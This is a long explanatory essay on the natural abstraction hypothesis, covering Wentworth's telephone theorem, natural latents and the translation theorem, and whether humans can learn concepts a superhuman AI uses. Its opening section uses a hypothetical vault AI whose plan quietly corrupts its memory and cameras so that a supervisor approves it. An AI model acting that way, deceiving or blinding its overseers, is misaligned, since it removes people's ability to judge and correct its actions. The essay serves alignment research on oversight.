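# The natural abstraction hypothesis and whether people can learn the concepts of superhuman AI

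## The argument from shared concepts to teachable ones

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world itself has compact summaries that very different learners come to use, and everyday human concepts such as "tree" or "wheel" are among them. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), gave the hypothesis its usual form in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. Much of the interest in it comes from what it would imply about very capable AI. The introductory AI safety website AISafety.info states that if the hypothesis is true, any thinking a very powerful AI does will be in concepts that humans can understand.

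The inference matters because people may have to approve plans they cannot follow. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a toy case in which an AI runs the machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. The AI searches through sequences of actions, many of them too complicated for a person to follow, and shows a human supervisor a prediction of what the camera will record. Suppose one sequence corrupts the system's memory through a quirk of transistors that depends on physics the supervisor has never learned. The actions look innocuous, and the predicted video shows a diamond on its pedestal. The supervisor has to approve or reject the sequence without the concept needed to judge it.

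The supervisor could ask the AI in ordinary words whether the diamond is still there, and trust the answer. Most of Christiano and colleagues' report is about how to train a system to answer such questions honestly. Alternatively, the supervisor could learn the missing concept and judge the plan directly, which would also give some check on the AI's answers. Whether people can do that depends on what concepts are and on where an AI gets its own.

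### Concepts, ontologies, representations and features

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls concepts the building blocks of thoughts. In an example from Shea's *Concepts* (2024), someone who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying, and can recombine either with other concepts. Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. Some identify it with a representation in the head, some with an abstract meaning, and some with an ability, so that having the concept "cat" amounts to telling cats from other things and drawing certain inferences about them. The abilities view is the most useful for questions about teaching because it provides a test of whether someone has a concept, and one can use the test without taking a side in the debate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct,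 reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, and allows that it may have no natural human description.

Many concepts are abstractions, meaning summaries that keep the information needed for some predictions and drop the rest. As AISafety.info points out, describing a wheel atom by atom would take more than 10^26 numbers, but a few numbers describing its shape, rotation and so on are enough to work out how it will affect other things.

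An ontology is the set of concepts a mind or model uses to describe the world. Two ontologies can cover the same facts without sharing any concepts. The vault's AI might record what is at every point in space, while the supervisor thinks in terms of "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country". Translating between these is easy, because one can find the point where the diamond is and check which of the supervisor's categories contains it. Translation will not always be this easy. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can even attempt to align values. For example, an instruction to guard the diamond is of little use to a system with no concept corresponding to "diamond".

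The AI systems at issue are mostly neural networks, which are layers of simple numerical units whose connections are adjusted during training until the network produces the right outputs. For a given input, each unit in a layer takes a value, and the pattern of those values is the network's representation of the input at that layer. This pattern can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes in the pattern, often as a direction in that space. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the further the point lies along a certain direction, the more strongly the network represents the input as furry.

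*Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that a layer with thousands of dimensions can hold millions of features, because their directions need only be nearly at right angles, and the resulting interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at once. Researchers have not settled on one definition of "feature". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) applies the word to any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature changes the behaviour associated with the concept.

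A concept is teachable if a person who lacks it can learn to apply it correctly to new cases, within human memory and a human amount of time. The cases must be new so that memorising examples isn't enough. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), which describes an attempt to teach grandmasters chess concepts from the program AlphaZero, uses a similar standard. In its example, a person who has grasped what a beak is can use that concept to identify birds. The learner must also be a person, because a concept that one machine can pass to another may still be out of reach for people. According to OpenAI's *interpretable machine learning through teaching*, when a "teacher" network and a "student" network train together, they can end up communicating through arbitrary examples that make no sense to humans.

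### The four premises

In these terms the inference runs as follows.

1. Compactness: the world has compact summaries that support prediction.
2. Convergence: capable learners, human and artificial, come to use the same summaries as concepts.
3. Learnability: a person who lacks one of these concepts can acquire it, within human memory and time.
4. Relevance: the concepts that decide whether a superhuman plan is good are among them.

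Therefore the concepts that decide whether a superhuman plan is good are teachable.

Learnability and relevance, if true, are enough to establish the conclusion. Compactness supplies the concepts they describe, and convergence is the main reason to believe them. If an AI draws on a common stock of concepts, its plans will presumably rest on concepts from that stock. If humans draw on it too, those concepts ought to suit human minds, though this second inference is much weaker than it looks.

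Compactness is the least disputed of the four premises, but it is a contingent fact about this universe, since some mathematical structures have no short summaries. If it failed everywhere, the other premises would be empty, so the failures worth worrying about are local, in domains where every detail counts. Cryptographic hashes are designed to have this property. A hash is a scrambled fingerprint of a file, and no partial description of the file helps anyone predict it. If a plan depended on something similar, there would be nothing to teach, even if the other premises held everywhere else. The relevant evidence comes from detailed simulations of physical systems, in which researchers can measure how much of the information about one part is still relevant to distant parts.

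Convergence can fail even in a world full of good summaries, because there may be more than one good set. Two models can make exactly the same testable predictions with radically different internal structures, a worry that *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) traces to the philosopher W. V. Quine. That paper proves conditions under which one model's concepts must translate into another's. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 analysis of Wentworth's research programme by Erik, Leon and Lawrence, contains a small example of the problem, though it uses the example to make another point. One learner records the positions of two particles on a line, while another records their centre of mass and the distance between them. The learners have not converged, but physicists use both descriptions, and a student can learn both in an afternoon. This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that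 people might learn an AI's concepts even if nothing pushes the two ontologies together.

Still, many researchers expect some pressure toward shared concepts. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) argues that two models of the same reality should resemble it, and therefore each other. To test this, researchers compare the representations of separately trained networks with one another and with those of human brains. Wentworth and Lorell think the evidence so far shows a high degree of convergence. They point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, that networks seem to contain a lot of structure that people can recognise, and that researchers have grafted and merged different networks. All of this evidence concerns fairly ordinary concepts. There were no data on generally superhuman systems when AISafety.info reviewed the question in 2024.

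### Why convergence does not give learnability

Even if convergence holds, matching a machine's concepts to human ones does not show how well people would learn concepts they lack, because every match involves a concept people already have. Erik and colleagues distinguish convergence from learnability for a related reason. Most learners might use abstractions from the same set but learn subsets that barely overlap, so an advanced AI could use natural abstractions that people do not understand. To rule this out, they need the further claim that general-purpose learners can in principle learn all natural abstractions, and they make an exception for anything too complex for a human brain. That exception is large and may well cover the concepts that make a superhuman system worth consulting.

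Two minds can also have the same information in forms that are not equally usable. Erik and colleagues give the extreme example of a one-way permutation, a scrambling that is easy to perform but practically impossible to undo. The scrambled and original versions contain the same information, so a theory that measures only the amount of information treats them as equivalent, even though someone who has only the scrambled version can do nothing with it.

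Training an AI that can explain what another AI knows may also take much more computation than training that other AI. Training improves a network through many small numerical corrections, and Christiano and colleagues see no reason why these should correspond to the steps of argument and experiment by which people come to understand things. They give the example of a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which could take far less computation than a system able to explain why a particular protein folds as it does. People might then be able to learn the concepts involved after a century of science, which would not help a supervisor who has to make a decision this month.

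Evidence about whether people can learn a concept therefore has to come from studying people. It can come from research on the limits of human memory and reasoning, or from trials in which people study a machine's concept and are then tested on new cases, as the grandmasters were in Schut and colleagues' study.

### Whether the deciding concepts are natural ones

Relevance can fail even if natural, learnable concepts are plentiful, because a plan may depend on concepts of another kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, expects roughly this. Replying to Wentworth's 2024 essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he granted that an AI may well have distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects more mismatch in concepts about actions and what they make possible, and much more in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own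 workings. For example, an AI might have no concept of "easy to understand". Because plans consist of actions, the mismatch would affect the concepts a supervisor most needs to understand. Wentworth's median expectation is that human concepts will mostly translate, but he gives Yudkowsky about a 10 to 20 percent chance of being basically right.

A plan might also be good without resting on any concept. Schut and colleagues note that superhuman ability can come from sheer computing power as well as from new knowledge or new ways of reasoning. If a chess move is best only because a search through millions of continuations found no refutation, there may be no pattern behind it for anyone to learn. Their method assumes that at least one concept underlies each plan. This is a reasonable working assumption in chess, but nobody has shown that it holds generally.

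The relevance requirement is in one respect weaker than it seems, because a supervisor needs only the concepts that determine whether a plan is good, not every concept involved in how it works. Someone who knows that the diamond is gone can reject the plan without knowing anything about transistors. But it is hard to find out that the diamond is gone when the plan also interferes with the cameras.

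To test relevance, researchers would have to find the features that drive decisions in systems that outperform people, and check how many correspond to human concepts. Little of this work has been done. Most interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, concentrates on concepts that people readily understand, and Barez and colleagues describe other concepts as underexplored. This focus also weakens the case for convergence, because researchers who look for familiar concepts will tend to find them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, count this confirmation bias among their field's standing problems. They suspect that even the concepts people and machines seem to share would differ on careful inspection.

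### Five cases

What a person would have to learn varies a great deal from one concept to another.

- **Already shared.** People and image-generating networks both have something that corresponds to "tree". Apart from possible differences of detail, there is nothing to teach.
- **In use but unnamed.** Many English speakers know the warm, sociable cosiness that the Dutch call *gezelligheid*. They lack only the word.
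- **New but learnable.** Someone from the tropics who has never seen snow has no concept of it, and acquires one from very few examples.
- **Open to pointing only.** In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised expert Go players with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. There may have been a general idea behind the move. People can refer to it as "the idea behind move 37", but Hewitt and colleagues, writing in 2025, judged that nobody yet understood it.
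- **Without a human counterpart.** Yudkowsky imagines an AI that sorts problems by how far they yield to seven different categories of methods. If those methods are foreign to people, no human concept comes close.

People can refer to a concept without understanding it, and the two are easy to confuse. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a name can refer to a person even if what speakers believe about him is false. People who say "Gödel" would still be referring to Gödel if someone else had proved the theorem they know him for. Similarly, a researcher can name a machine's concept and use the name in instructions to the machine without being able to say which new cases the concept covers.

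People will be able to learn some concepts they can now only point to, once somebody finds a way to teach them. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models act as tutors that track what a learner knows and teach what lies just beyond it. They take the idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best on tasks they can manage with guidance but not yet alone. Such a tutor needs a related human idea to start from, and there may be none for a concept without any human counterpart. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke thinks there may be concepts that human beings never acquire because of their intellectual limitations. If a plan's merits depended on one of those concepts, the supervisor would again have to ask the AI questions and decide whether to trust the answers.

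## What makes an abstraction natural

Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* breaks the hypothesis into three claims.

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself.
- Human-compatibility: those summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: many different kinds of mind learn to use approximately the same summaries.

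"Far away" can mean distant in time as well as in space. When Wentworth wrote this in April 2021, he considered abstractability and human-compatibility empirical questions, and hoped to prove theorems about convergence.

Abstractability makes the compactness premise more definite by specifying which information a good summary keeps. An engineer can use the rule that voltage equals current times resistance to predict how a resistor affects the rest of a circuit, without tracking the motion of its molecules. The molecules affect their neighbours, but noise wipes out those effects before they reach other components. Wentworth thinks that science generally relies on this. Anything from the weather to the phase of the moon could conceivably influence how fast a sled slides down a hill, yet someone who controls perhaps a dozen variables will get a consistent speed.

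### How chaos leaves a summary

The standard example is a gas in a sealed box, which physicists can model as a crowd of tiny balls bouncing off one another and the walls. Suppose an observer measures the position and velocity of every ball very precisely, but not perfectly. When two balls collide, a tiny difference in where they touch makes a larger difference to where they go, so the observer's error multiplies with every collision. The essay *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* describes how the large-scale behaviour of the gas comes to depend on later and later decimal places of the starting positions, and eventually on digits that the observer never measured. From then on, the observer can only guess where any particular ball is.

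Collisions leave the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box unchanged, so an error about the energy does not grow. Errors about individual balls grow exponentially, so better instruments can predict their motion for only slightly longer. After that, the best forecast anyone can make is the most uncertain one that fits the three unchanged quantities. For the balls' speeds, this is the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution. A superintelligence would end up tracking the same three quantities as a physics student unless it could measure the starting conditions perfectly.

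Even a small gap in knowledge can ruin a prediction. The same essay considers a rule that turns a million input bits into one output bit, with the output for each possible input chosen by a coin toss. Someone who knows all but 50 of the bits still faces 2^50 possible inputs, of which almost exactly half give a 1. Knowing the other 999,950 bits therefore gives less than a quadrillionth of a bit of information about the output. Almost all rules with many inputs behave like this. Quantities such as energy, which can be estimated well from imprecise measurements, are rare exceptions, and the essay suggests that natural concepts come from them.

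The gas example is attractive because it depends so little on the observer's mind. Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025), the latest of his yearly accounts of the research, calls this approach "territory-first" because it looks for the reason a concept is natural in the physical system and not in whoever is thinking about it. The approach is hard to extend from gases to ordinary concepts. There is no conservation law for windows, for example. And a historian can ask whether an ancient chronicle is accurate even if the evidence has disappeared and nothing in the future depends on the answer. Wentworth accepts that chaos in physical systems does not account for every human abstraction.

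### Redundancy

Some concepts that no conservation law protects are natural in a looser sense, because the information is redundant, meaning that it appears in many places. Wentworth's example is the rotation speed of a spinning gear. One can work it out from any small patch of the metal, using the average velocity of the atoms in the patch and their distance from the axle. But one can't work out how a particular atom is jiggling from a distant patch.

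Pencils usually have a graphite core, and someone who doesn't know this can learn it from any of millions of pencils and apply it to the others. The same is true of the DNA sequence that trees of one species share. If a single tree were all that remained of the Earth, much of its sequence wouldn't help predict anything elsewhere. But because there are whole forests of similar trees, the sequence counts as a natural abstraction, even though it is far too long for anyone to hold in mind.

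Wentworth turned the idea into a procedure. It starts with a system described by many variables, such as the motion in each patch of the gear. It erases one variable and redraws it at random in a way that fits all the others, then repeats this with other variables for a long time. Any information about the starting state that survives must be redundant. The gear's rotation speed survives because each redrawn patch has to match the rest, while the details of individual atoms soon disappear. As Erik and colleagues note, this is essentially Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical algorithm, although statisticians usually want the influence of the starting state to disappear quickly. Wentworth and Lorell now work with a related definition, the natural latent, which is mainly used to prove when one mind's concepts translate into another's.

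### The telephone theorem

Information that matters far away is closely related to information that is redundant. *The Telephone Theorem*, which Wentworth published in August 2021, links the two. It is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. According to the theorem, information that passes through many layers, such as the layers of air between a hot toaster and a distant thermometer, is in the long run either perfectly conserved or completely lost.

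In the proof, M₀ is the original message and M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on are the successive layers. Each layer depends on the original only through the layer before it. The mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ) is the number of bits of information that layer n alone provides about the original.

1. I(M₀; Mₙ) can never rise from one layer to the next, because a copy of a copy cannot contain anything about the original that the first copy lacked.
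2. It cannot fall below zero either. A quantity that never rises and has a floor must approach some limit.
3. Close to that limit, each step loses almost nothing, so neighbouring layers support almost the same conclusions about M₀.
4. Let f(Mₙ) stand for those conclusions, that is, the probability that someone who sees Mₙ should give to each possible original. If a step loses exactly nothing, the corresponding value for the next layer must equal f(Mₙ) with certainty. All the surviving information therefore lies in a quantity on which neighbouring layers agree.

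In the gas, the layers are snapshots of the box at successive times, and the quantity that stays the same across them includes the energy. The limit in the second step can also be zero, and then nothing about the original is preserved.

The agreement only has to be exact in the limit, and Wentworth uses pieces of string to show why this matters. Someone cuts two strings to match an original and throws the original away, then cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. Every cut adds an independent error, so no string exactly matches the one it copies. But the average length changes less with each generation, because the errors cancel out as the number of strings grows. The average ends up as informative about the original as a single string cut directly from it. Information about pencils and trees presumably survives in the same way, since many noisy copies together can preserve information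 that one noisy copy would lose.

### What the theorems leave open

One reader replied to Wentworth's essay that the mathematics seemed close to tautological. The reader argued that keeping every conclusion a layer supports obviously keeps everything relevant, and that losses obviously cannot go on forever. This is a little harsh, but the proof does leave a gap, because it does not show that the surviving quantity has to be something simple like energy. If it did, the theorem would be a strong reason to believe in compact concepts. As it stands, the surviving quantity could be as complicated as the system.

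Erik and colleagues likewise note that the theorems as a whole do not show that the summaries are small. Wentworth had called abstractability "basically proven", but later conceded that he had been overexcited and the claim was too strong. He also told Erik and colleagues that one proof he had been counting on was wrong. It was supposed to show that once the summary is known, the remaining details follow a simple statistical form. He gave an 80 percent chance that the statement itself was false.

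Another problem is that the early theorems describe infinite limits. The rotation speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise erases all information about the gear before it reaches another galaxy. Most useful concepts apply at intermediate distances, where the telephone theorem makes no prediction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had pursued a similar idea, studied the theorem about redrawn variables and found that it requires infinitely many of them. He objected that it could not explain the concept of a window, because there are only finitely many windows. Soares thought someone could probably repair the theorem, and Wentworth agreed that the finite case had proved harder than he expected. Wentworth and Lorell later developed natural latents, largely in response to this problem.

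Redundancy also depends on the variables used to describe a system. Erik Jenner and two colleagues used their example of two particles on a line to show this. If the particles are always on the same side of a central point, each position carries information about the other. That redundancy disappears if the variables are instead the centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Wentworth replied that physics favours some descriptions, because things interact directly only with their neighbours, and no creature's senses deliver a scrambled mixture of information from five distant places. Jenner was not convinced, since physicists find it reasonable to describe a large cloud of particles by its centre of mass. I think Wentworth's reply works for many everyday objects, but it does not yet give a general rule for choosing the variables.

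Experiments could settle some of this, but there have been few. In April 2021 Wentworth simulated a network of randomly connected variables and compared two distant regions of 110 variables each. Only about three to ten dimensions of information linked them, which supports abstractability in a toy setting. The result is not evidence about human-compatibility, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network. Almost two years later, Erik and colleagues found it worrying that no major test had followed. As of *The Plan*, the theory helps identify which information a summary should contain, but not how a mind would naturally represent it or what laws connect one summary to another.

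### Four claims about learners

These results describe physical systems, not the minds that are claimed to converge on the same abstractions. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth said his mathematics did not yet address which kinds of agent would end up with the same abstractions. Erik and colleagues split the claim that minds share abstractions into four parts, numbered 1a to 1d.

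- 1a: Most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same, relatively small set of abstractions.
- 1b: That set is roughly discrete, so its members do not shade into one another.
- 1c: Most general-purpose learners can learn all of the abstractions in the set.
- 1d: Humans and machine-learning models are among the systems that use them.

The convergence premise corresponds to 1a, 1b and 1d, and the learnability premise to 1c. Nothing on the list corresponds to relevance.

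The case for a shared set (1a) is that minds are much smaller than the world, so they have to discard most of what happens in it, and much of what they discard would be useless to any of them. A mouse fleeing a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each hair moves, because the effects of those movements vanish before they reach the mouse. One system might track a gear's speed and another its temperature, but no system tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom. Soares doubts that this narrows the set enough. He expects that any definition loose enough to include windows will allow a huge number of natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals will determine which ones it uses.

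Wentworth's working guess is that the claim covers "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which include both evolved brains and trained networks. If he is right, 1d follows.

### Whether concepts come in discrete units

A gear has a rotation speed ω and a temperature T. Both are redundant, and so is the mixture aω + bT for any numbers a and b. Changing a and b slightly gives another mixture that keeps slightly different information, so there are endlessly many. Nobody uses such mixtures as concepts, but redundancy alone does not rule them out. Erik and colleagues point out that the mathematics defines all the redundant information at once and does not divide it into separate concepts. Wentworth reports some progress since then, using natural latents to pick out components such as the individual wires and transistors of a circuit.

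Discreteness matters for teaching because it makes mistakes easier to find. If there were concepts arbitrarily close to the one an AI uses, a person could learn one of those instead, agree with the AI on every practice case, and disagree on the case that decides whether a plan is safe. If even the most similar alternative is very different, a few well-chosen cases should reveal the mistake.

The best evidence for discreteness is how quickly children learn words. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth considers a million-bit image. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort all such images into apples and non-apples, and a learner who started with no preference among them would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples to find the right one. Babies need one or two, so they must begin with a short list of candidates. Natural abstractions would explain where that list comes from.

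The argument establishes that babies have strong expectations about what a word could mean. It is less clear that these expectations come from the world, since babies and the adults who teach them have nearly identical brains. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, mentioned that neural networks can memorise random images with random labels, but take longer to do so than with real images. So at least one very different kind of learner also learns some categories more easily than others, though not necessarily the ones people find easy.

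### Useful concepts and unique ones

Critics also argue that concepts depend on what someone is trying to do. Traditional Polynesian navigators keep track of a voyage by picturing a third island, besides the one they left and the one they are heading for, and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was a refuge in emergencies, which made little sense because it is sometimes imaginary. The navigators had great difficulty with the bird's-eye charts that Western sailors use. The two groups used different concepts even though they crossed the same kind of sea and had the same kind of brain.

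Wentworth answers such objections by arguing that a mind's goals influence which natural abstractions it picks up, but not which ones are available. An alien with no interest in the surface of the Earth would have no concept of a tree, rather than a concept slightly different from "tree". This is plausible for trees but less plausible for the reflective concepts that worry Yudkowsky. A commenter on *The Plan* suggests that "love" and "humour" may be natural for humans but not for an AI.

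The hypothesis can therefore mean either that the world contains useful abstractions or that it contains only one set of them. The navigators' example is evidence against the second claim but not the first. It is also not evidence that their abstractions cannot be taught to others, because scholars eventually worked out what the third island was for.

Philosophers have a related debate about natural kinds, categories that reflect real structure in the world and not just human convention. In the 1950s Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence supports both descriptions equally, but they lead to different predictions about later emeralds. "Grue" looks like an artificial mixture to us, as aω + bT does, but Goodman noticed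 that "green" would look like the mixture to someone brought up on "grue" and its counterpart "bleen". The puzzle about which variables to use for two particles has the same form.

Goodman himself answered that people should trust the words that have served them well in past predictions. Quine thought that natural selection had given humans an inborn sense of similarity that roughly fits the world. That would explain why people agree with one another, but it gives less reason to expect a machine to agree with them. Richard Boyd's account is closest to Wentworth's. Boyd saw a natural kind as a cluster of properties that some underlying mechanism keeps together, so that finding a few of the properties is a guide to the rest. Shared ancestry, for example, does this for the members of a species. Wentworth's version extends to manufactured things. Erik and colleagues think cars are probably as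 natural an abstraction as trees, whereas philosophers disagree about whether artefacts can be natural kinds.

### Whether every general learner can learn them

The case for teachability depends mainly on 1c, which has the least theory behind it. Its intuitive support comes from examples like snow, which are all concepts that some humans already have. If there were natural abstractions that humans couldn't learn, they would never appear among these examples.

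Erik and colleagues found no theorem showing that any kind of training or selection leads to natural abstractions, let alone to all of them. The existing results measure how much information a summary carries, but not how hard the summary is to learn. One reviewer of their analysis wanted the research to draw on learning theory, which studies how many examples and how much computation a learner needs.

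Another comment on *The Plan* gives a rough idea of how much the time needed to learn a solution could vary. Networks learn by making small changes and keeping the ones that help. Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts and is useless until every part is in place. The network would have to find the whole arrangement by chance, and the expected time grows exponentially with the number of parts. If it can instead learn the parts in groups that each help a little, the time depends mostly on the largest group, which might contain only 50 parts. The commenter had not worked this out formally, but standard training is known to fail in practice on some problems for this reason. One is finding which of many input bits count towards a total when the only feedback is whether the total is odd or even.

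People learn differently from networks, but they too usually reach difficult concepts through easier ones that are useful in their own right, as students reach calculus through algebra. A person's chance of learning a machine's concept may therefore depend on whether a series of intermediate concepts leads to it, each small enough to grasp and useful enough to test. The theory of natural abstractions does not guarantee that such a series exists.

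## When one mind's concept can be translated into another's

Wentworth and Lorell extend the theory from physical systems to minds. They imagine two minds, Alice and Bob, who each learn a model of the same environment. Their models make identical predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with quite different latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that a model posits. They work out when Alice can be certain, without knowing which latent Bob uses, that hers is a function of his. If it is, anyone who knew the value of his could in principle calculate the value of hers.

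### Mediation and redundancy

A latent L mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent for anyone who knows L:

P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L)

L accounts for all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two long runs of rolls of the same loaded die. Someone who doesn't know how the die is loaded can learn about the second run from the first, because many sixes in one suggest many sixes in the other. Someone who knows exactly how the die is loaded learns nothing more about the second run from the first, so the loading mediates between the runs.

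A latent R is redundant if X₁ and X₂ are each enough to determine it alone. That is, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The colour of a bicycle is roughly like this in a photograph, because any small patch of the frame shows it.

A natural latent is one that both mediates and is redundant. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes very close to being one, because distant regions share it and almost nothing else. Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ obey a strict constraint f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) and are otherwise independent.

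In real cases, a latent usually meets the mediation and redundancy conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in each, in bits. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still carry about each other when L is known. The redundancy error is H(R | Xᵢ), the uncertainty about R that remains after seeing only one observable, Xᵢ.

### Why a mediator determines every redundant latent

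The central theorem is that if L mediates between X₁ and X₂, and R is redundant over them, then R is a function of L. The proof is short in the exact case.

1. Fix a value of L. Because L mediates, X₁ and X₂ are now independent.
2. f₁(X₁) depends only on X₁, and f₂(X₂) only on X₂, so these are independent too.
3. Both are equal to R, so they always agree. Let p be the probability that R has some particular value. The probability that both functions give that value is p, because they agree, and also p × p, because they are independent. So p = p², and p must be 0 or 1.
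4. R therefore has only one possible value once L is fixed, which is what it means for R to be a function of L.

If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the conclusion:

H(R | L) ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin. Carol thinks every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips the coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The coin's bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority side in the first batch is nearly redundant, since the second batch will almost always have the same majority unless the coin is close to fair. Carol can estimate the bias to within about 0.03 either way from 1,000 flips, so the majority is in real doubt for roughly 6 percent of the possible biases, with about one bit of uncertainty for each. The full calculation gives a redundancy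 error of 0.058 bits.

The bound therefore implies that someone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the majority side. Only the second batch contributes any error, and counting it once lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

The bound gets worse as the number of observables grows, so grouping them helps. For example, treating a thousand rolls of a die as a thousand separate observables gives a poor guarantee, but treating them as two batches of 500 gives a much better one.

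### The translation theorem

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each has a latent that mediates between them. Then Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural.

One direction follows directly from the theorem that any mediator determines a redundant latent. Bob's latent is a mediator, so it determines Alice's latent if hers is redundant.

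For the other direction, suppose Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent. This mediates trivially, because someone who already knows X₁ has nothing more to learn about it from X₂. He could equally well use X₂. A guarantee that covers every choice Bob could make has to cover both of these, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the definition of redundancy.

If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, Alice's latent is a function of Bob's and Bob's is a function of Alice's, so the two contain the same information under different labels. Wentworth and Lorell also apply the theorem to the history of science. If a physicist's concepts are natural latents, the physicist can be sure they will survive in any later theory that makes the same predictions about the same two parts of the world and explains the connections between those parts, much as Newtonian gravity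 survives as a limiting case of general relativity.

A small example shows what translates and what doesn't. Let X₁ consist of a shared bit a and a noise bit c₁, and let X₂ consist of the same bit a and a noise bit c₂. All three bits are independent fair coin tosses.

| Latent | Mediates? | Redundant? |
|---|---|---|
| a | yes | yes |
| a and c₁ together | yes | no |
| c₁ alone | no | no |
| nothing | no | yes |

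Only a is natural. If Alice's latent is a, she can count on Bob having it in some form, because any latent that left a in doubt would also leave X₁ and X₂ correlated. If her latent also includes c₁, she loses this guarantee, because Bob might use a alone, which gives no information about c₁. His model would then predict the data as well as hers but lack one bit of her concept.

### What noise does to a natural latent

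A little noise can destroy an exact natural latent. Suppose that in one case out of a hundred, a random bit replaces the copy of a in X₂. X₁ and X₂ still share 0.955 bits of information, compared with 1 bit before. But *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) explains that no nontrivial quantity can now be determined with certainty from either variable alone, so there is no exact natural latent. The essay traces this to results in information theory from the 1970s. The approximate theorem still gives a tight bound in this case. The bit a still mediates exactly between X₁ and X₂, and someone who sees only X₂ has 0.045 bits of uncertainty about a, so any mediator Bob uses determines a to within 0.09 bits.

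Noise does set a limit on how natural a latent can be. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), by the same researcher, considers two observers who watch one room through different cameras. It defines a remainder for each observer, which is the information about the latent that the other camera would still add. For any latent L and any pair of observables,

total remainder = I(L; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | L)

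The first term is all the information that L carries about the observables, the second is the information the observables share with each other, and the third is the mediation error. In the two-bit example, the latent a gives 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The latent that also includes c₁ gives 2 − 1 + 0 = 1, and the extra bit is c₁.

When two noisy measurements have a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and a latent explains their whole connection, each observer's remainder approaches half a bit as the measurements become more alike. It drops to zero only when the measurements are identical. The loaded die behaves similarly. If Alice and Bob see separate long runs of rolls of the same length, adding his run to hers would double her data, which sharpens her estimate by half a bit however much data she started with.

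The essay concludes that an AI's version of any shared concept will differ somewhat from ours. This may be true, but the half bit is less alarming than it sounds, because it lies in the finest digits of the estimate, which matter for few decisions. A coarser concept, such as which side of Carol's coin comes up more often, also avoids most of the problem. Its redundancy error is tiny, although it leaves much of the connection between her two batches unexplained. The two observers in the essay also see different data, whereas Alice and Bob in the translation theorem both model X₁ and X₂.

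### What the theorem gives a teacher

When an AI teaches a person, the AI is Alice and the person is Bob. If the AI's concept is a natural latent, whatever the person uses to explain the same observables already determines that concept. If the roles are swapped, the theorem applies to finding a human concept inside an AI, for example to ask the AI about the diamond.

The theorem does not establish teachability, because it assumes that both parties predict the data equally well, and an AI worth learning from usually predicts something better than people do. In the two-bit example, suppose the AI has noticed that X₁ and X₂ share a bit, a, but the person thinks they are unrelated. Mediation is a condition on each party's own model, and the person's model has no connection to explain, so an empty latent mediates perfectly. The AI's concept is a, and nobody can recover a from an empty latent.

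A small difference in predictions can also cause a large failure of translation. Wentworth and Lorell had described this problem a year earlier, in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). In their example, a cable carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, but allows a 1 in 2^50 chance that it is unrelated noise. The other is almost certain that the output is noise, but allows a 1 in 2^50 chance that it copies the input. By a standard measure, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits. Yet the whole million-bit message is very nearly a natural latent for the first agent, while the empty latent is very nearly natural for the second.

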